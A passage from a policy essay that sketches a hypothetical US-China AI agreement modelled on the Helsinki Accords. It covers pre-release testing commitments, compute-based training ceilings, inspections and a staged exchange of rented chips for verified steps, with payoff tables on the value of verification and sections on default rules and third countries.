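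A promise that each model will be safe is therefore impossible to check. A drafter can instead ask developers to run listed tests, publish the results and wait a set time before release. Chinese companies have already promised some of this. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, under a think tank that belongs to China's industry ministry. They promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, and to be open about what the models can do.

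The Chinese commitments closely resemble those that companies from several countries made in Seoul that May. But unlike the Chinese text, the Seoul text centres on red lines, which are levels of risk at which a company must act. Singer thinks Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to encourage the industry. If he is right, Washington might get tests without offering anything in return, but have to offer chips or other benefits for a promise to stop when a test goes badly.

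Companies need little encouragement to guard their model weights, because rivals would like to steal them. But they also keep their security methods secret, which makes a promise to protect the weights hard to check. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could confirm that protections are adequate without seeing the weights, as nuclear inspectors do with sensitive plants. The larger difficulty is that many leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights. For them, the useful commitment is to test a model more thoroughly before publishing it, since nobody can take it back afterwards.

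An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds satisfies the wording on the use of force that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Each government could publish a list of those decisions and invite observers to military exercises, as the Helsinki states did. Observers would see how the staff had been trained, but not what they would do in a war.

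### Limits on training

A limit on training is the only one of these commitments that clearly needs something in exchange, and it is also the hardest to check. Most proposals set the limit as a number of operations because computing power is easier to measure than danger. The limits in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass the lowest in about half a minute, and companies have already far exceeded the highest.

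Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so one proposal has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Other researchers think governments may need to revise it every couple of months. A low threshold also covers many models. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Inspectors could examine 30 models closely, but probably not 200.

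Developers can also stay below a threshold by moving computing work out of the final training run, which is all that Epoch AI's estimates cover. OpenAI probably used less computing power for GPT-5's final run than for the earlier GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more in total, including experiments. A limit on single runs would not cover those experiments.

Bucknall and colleagues call the methods for checking the use of computing power "nascent". They think rivals could develop these methods together at fairly low risk, because confirming how much computing power a company used does not help anyone build a better model. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests. Each side might suspect the other of adding a hidden way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and offering rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

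Inspectors could also learn too much about a data centre's security. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar worry about military flights by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution and letting the observed country supply the aircraft. In a data centre, the host could supply an agreed meter that shows inspectors only the number of chips and the electricity they use.

Renting would also make it easier to check how chips are used. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model, but this would help only with chips that Chinese companies rent. A limit that covered Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre would need inspectors or hardware that reports its own use, and such hardware still requires a lot of research.

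### An illustrative package

The package below is a hypothetical example that neither government has proposed, and its numbers only illustrate how the parts would fit together. It would be politically binding, like the Final Act, and would last two years.

| Basket | Terms | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Shared dangers | Both governments report listed incidents within three days, publish the military decisions that need human approval, and promise not to steal each other's model weights | None; the terms apply from signature |
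| II. Computing power and services | Washington licenses rented computing power for Chinese companies, in approved data centres outside China; both governments share tools for detecting disease outbreaks | Computing power in four instalments |
| III. Limits and checks | Both countries register training runs above 10^27 operations, publish listed tests before releasing a model, admit inspectors and, from month 12, start no run above 10^29 | Each instalment in Basket II follows a checked step |

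The ceiling of 10^29 allows for growth. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest will pass 10^28 in the spring of 2027 and 10^29 in the autumn of 2028. The ceiling in a package signed in 2027 would then start to limit training soon after the package took effect. American companies would probably reach it first, and Chinese companies could keep catching up. A common ceiling would therefore narrow the American lead, unlike a slowdown that preserved the gap between the two countries. Beijing might accept the ceiling in return for less computing power, but Washington would find it harder to accept.

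The equal-weight clause is modelled on the Helsinki paragraph under which governments were to apply all ten principles equally. It could read: "The three baskets have equal weight. Neither party will treat a term in one as optional because it has carried out a term in another." Without this clause, Beijing could call the inspections a courtesy, and Washington could call the licences a separate trade matter.

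The rule that all parts of the package have equal weight applies to how the parties interpret the text, not to which parts they may suspend. The incident channel in Basket I stays open even if everything else fails, because both governments want it and would need it most in a crisis. If either could close it to protest about an inspection, the package would have turned an agreement that requires no concessions into a bargaining tool.

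The payment arrives in growing instalments:

| Month | Checked step | Rented chips after the step | Operations possible by the next date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Both governments exchange lists of large AI data centres | 10,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 6 | Inspectors have visited sites that the other government chose | 30,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 12 | Developers have published the listed tests, and outsiders have repeated a sample | 60,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
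| 18 | Inspectors have found no unregistered run in the past year | 100,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 |

Chinese companies would need just over 18 months to do as much computing as xAI did for Grok 4. If the package collapsed after a year, they would have done 38 per cent of that computing. If Washington had shipped the 30,000 chips instead, the companies could have finished the rest in another 13 months.

The instalments grow because Beijing gives up more with each step. Suppose that it loses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 points by taking the four steps and that the instalments are worth 3 points in total. If each instalment is worth 0.75, Beijing does best to take the first three steps and skip the last. If the instalments follow the proportions in the table and are worth 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, every step is worth taking. This example assumes that Beijing values the rented chips at 3 points, which its indifference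 to the H200 makes doubtful.

The package has three engineers decide, by majority vote, whether a step is complete. One is from the United States, one from China, and one from a neutral country named in the text. They judge only facts, such as whether a meter reading matches a declaration. If the two governments had to agree, the one at fault could block the finding, and Beijing would not trust Washington to decide alone.

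The response to default is also in the text:

- If a report is late or incomplete, its author has 30 days to correct it, and the next instalment waits.
- If a government refuses an inspection or the engineers find an unregistered run, rented access stops within a week.
- If Washington withholds an instalment after a step is complete, China may suspend inspections and ignore the ceiling until Washington grants it.
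- If American companies break the limits, China may do the same until inspectors confirm that they have stopped.
- Access returns as soon as the engineers confirm a correction, without new talks.

The last rule is meant to end the penalty when the breach ends, which the Jackson-Vanik conditions did not do. Washington would also have to promise not to cut rented access over an unrelated dispute, though a future president could break that promise as easily as any other.

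American companies would find Basket III hardest to accept. The limits apply to both countries, so Chinese inspectors would read meters in Texas and American inspectors would read them in Inner Mongolia. Beijing would almost certainly refuse to admit inspectors if the United States did not.

### The one-third threshold with checks

In the last version of the Helsinki example, the deal was worthwhile for the West only if it expected to get more than a third of the promised contacts. Delivering benefits in stages changes that calculation, because a partner who fails a check gets nothing for that step.

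Suppose each step is worth three times as much to Washington as its instalment costs. An instalment that costs 1 then brings Washington a net gain of 2 if Beijing carries out the step, and a loss of 1 if Beijing cheats and nobody notices. If inspectors catch the cheating, Washington keeps the instalment and loses nothing. Let p be the chance that Beijing carries out the step and q the chance that cheating goes unnoticed. Washington gains on average if 2p is greater than q(1 - p), so p must be greater than q ÷ (2 + q). Without any checks, q is 1 and the threshold is one third, as before.

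But with limits on training, Washington loses more than the instalment if it holds back its own companies while China secretly goes ahead. Suppose it loses another 2 points, so that it loses 3 in all when cheating goes undetected.

| Share of cheating that the checks catch | Threshold if Washington loses only the payment | Threshold if it also held itself back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |
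| Half | 20 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Two thirds | 14 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Four fifths | 9 per cent | 23 per cent |

Published tests belong in the middle column. If a Chinese developer quietly skips one, Washington has wasted some rented computing power but has not slowed its own companies, so it could accept these promises in trade even from a partner it hardly trusts. The training ceiling belongs in the last column. Checks would have to catch two thirds of violations just to bring the threshold back to one third, and nobody knows what share today's methods would catch. The illustrative package therefore starts the ceiling only at month 12, after the first inspections.

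If Beijing kept its commitments as poorly as Moscow kept its commitments on emigration between 1975 and 1987, it would fail most of the checks and receive few instalments. Computing power can be divided into instalments of any size, but recognition of a frontier could not be, so Western governments in 1975 could not have tied it to exit visas in this way.

### Belgrade and Bern as tests

The Belgrade delegates deadlocked over a concluding document. The illustrative package does not require one at its reviews in months 12 and 24, because the existing terms and instalments continue whether or not the governments agree. Each review begins with two weeks examining the past year's record, and the governments can make new proposals only after that.

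This would have prevented the Belgrade deadlock, but only for two years. After that, both governments would have to agree to extend the package, and either could hold out for better terms. The drafters could reduce this risk by keeping the terms in force for another six months while talks continued. A longer term would delay the problem but tie both governments to thresholds that were going out of date.

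A Chinese official could describe questions about a Chinese laboratory as intervention in internal affairs, as the Soviet ambassador did with questions about prisoners at Belgrade. Under this package, each government therefore agrees in advance to answer a fixed list of questions on chips, electricity, registered runs and tests. Questions outside the list would still cause offence. The list may also omit the most worrying development because nobody thought to include it.

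At Bern, governments preferred releasing named people to accepting a general rule. Beijing could similarly delay one model that worried Washington while refusing to register the others. The instalments therefore depend on compliance across all sites or models over a period, and a single well-publicised favour does not count. Under the package, no later text may weaken a term already in force. One of Washington's complaints about the Bern draft was that it would have weakened existing terms.

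These rules could not save the package if one government stopped wanting it. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could end the inspections within days. The instalments would limit Washington's loss to computing power that Chinese companies had already used. The incident channel is the part most worth saving, but Beijing has closed military channels during disputes before and might close this one regardless of the agreement's terms.

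### If the partners are third countries

Most countries do not train the most advanced models, so Washington would gain little from a ceiling on their training runs. It would ask them to stop chips from being diverted, register large data centres on their territory, and require the same tests as other countries before a model goes on sale. The Gulf deals already exchange chips for some security promises of this kind. Inspectors can check such promises more easily than a training limit, because chips have serial numbers and data centres use a lot of electricity.

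Different benefits would suit these countries. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and they can't use a model until someone builds a network. The paper also calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model, at about $18 a month, cost 9 per cent of average monthly income in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, but a poorer government might still prefer cheap access, training for its engineers or cash to a share of a data centre. These benefits also add less to dangerous capability than chips do.

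The rule that stops benefits within a week would be too harsh for such a partner. China could replace much of what it lost, but a small country whose hospitals relied on an American model could not. Dennis and colleagues fear that benefit sharing could become coercive if a country comes to depend on a service and its supplier then threatens to withdraw it over an unrelated issue. The agreement would need a longer notice period, an exemption for essential services, and a ban on withdrawing access for unrelated reasons. Weaker penalties make promises easier to break, but a breach by a country without its own advanced models is also less dangerous.

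A package with many members would also need a different way of making decisions. If fifty governments each had a veto, any of them could hold out for a private benefit, as Malta did at Helsinki. Washington could more simply offer everyone the same terms and let each government accept or refuse. But that resembles the diffusion rule, which other governments had no part in writing. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to help design any scheme, and recall that the Non-Proliferation Treaty created lasting resentment between nuclear and non-nuclear states. One compromise is to let members vote on later changes and on the choice of inspectors, but not give them a veto.

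Richer third countries could instead develop AI together. Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries outside the United States and China pool their computing power, researchers and data to train advanced models. They argue that buying American or Chinese AI makes a country dependent on a supplier who can restrict access, but that a country may fall behind if it refuses to buy. The European Union plans five large centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, so any one of them would match all the chips offered in the illustrative package.

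The memo's view that such a group could keep up is optimistic. By its own estimate, a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $500 million in 2025, and the members would have to agree on where to build and whom to admit. But even a facility some way behind the frontier would strengthen the members' bargaining position, because they would rely less on rented American chips and Washington would have to offer them more for the same promises.
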